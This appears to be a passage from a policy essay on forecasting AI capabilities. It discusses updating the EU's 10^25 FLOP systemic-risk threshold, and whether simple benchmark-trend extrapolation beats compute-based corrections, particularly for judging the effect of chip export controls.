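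In July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026, the European Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews. By Lucas's argument, changing the threshold according to a published schedule and formula would also make developers' responses easier to predict than changing it occasionally after political negotiation.

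The Commission is considering industry-wide forecasts that cover compute capacity, algorithmic efficiency and data, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. Separate figures for capacity and efficiency would help distinguish a stockpile from a better training method. But if developers supply the figures and the Commission uses them to set duties, developers will have a reason to distort them.

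### The case for a simple trend

All these corrections require numbers that forecasters can estimate only roughly, so a simple trend with wide error bars may predict better than a detailed model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation has worked reasonably well in related fields, for example with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. However, extrapolation cannot predict sudden breaks.

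Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and fitted a straight line to the best models' scores over time, without using compute. A line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. This was a hard test because every model that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model, a type that had only just appeared.

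Extrapolating compute would have produced bad forecasts over the same period. On the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but it used less than GPT-4.5 and outperformed it on many tasks. Epoch expected GPT-6 to return to the trend of rising compute. But Ho and colleagues' result is only one test over one year, and the record-setting models came mostly from American companies that could buy the latest chips, so it is weak evidence of how well a simple trend would predict the capabilities of developers under export controls.

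Correcting a forecast for an effect reduces the average squared error only if the effect is larger than the standard error of its unbiased estimate. Leaving out a real effect adds the square of that effect to the average squared error, while including the estimate adds the square of its standard error. With a dozen models from each of two groups, and the usual scatter between models, the standard error of a difference in efficiency is about 0.20 log-odds. Ignoring a scarcity effect of 0.10 would add 0.01 to the squared error and estimating it would add 0.04, so the correction would make the forecast worse. Ignoring a stockpile effect of 0.48 would add 0.23, so correcting for it would improve the forecast even with an equally rough estimate.

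Forecasters who look for a new explanation after every miss will also find false ones. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting accelerations gave a false alarm 38 per cent of the time.

Wide error bars may be enough when forecasting a single model's score. In the two-year example, the baseline forecast is 68 per cent, with an 80 per cent range of 53 to 80 that allows only for the ordinary scatter among one developer's models. That range includes the score predicted under each of the three diagnoses. Lucas thought his argument only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasts.

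The range is less useful to a government deciding whether to lift its export controls, because the simple trend gives the same forecast either way. The government needs to know how many more chips developers would obtain and whether they would keep their gains in efficiency. Even rough estimates of both would be more useful than a precise trend from a period when the controls were in force.
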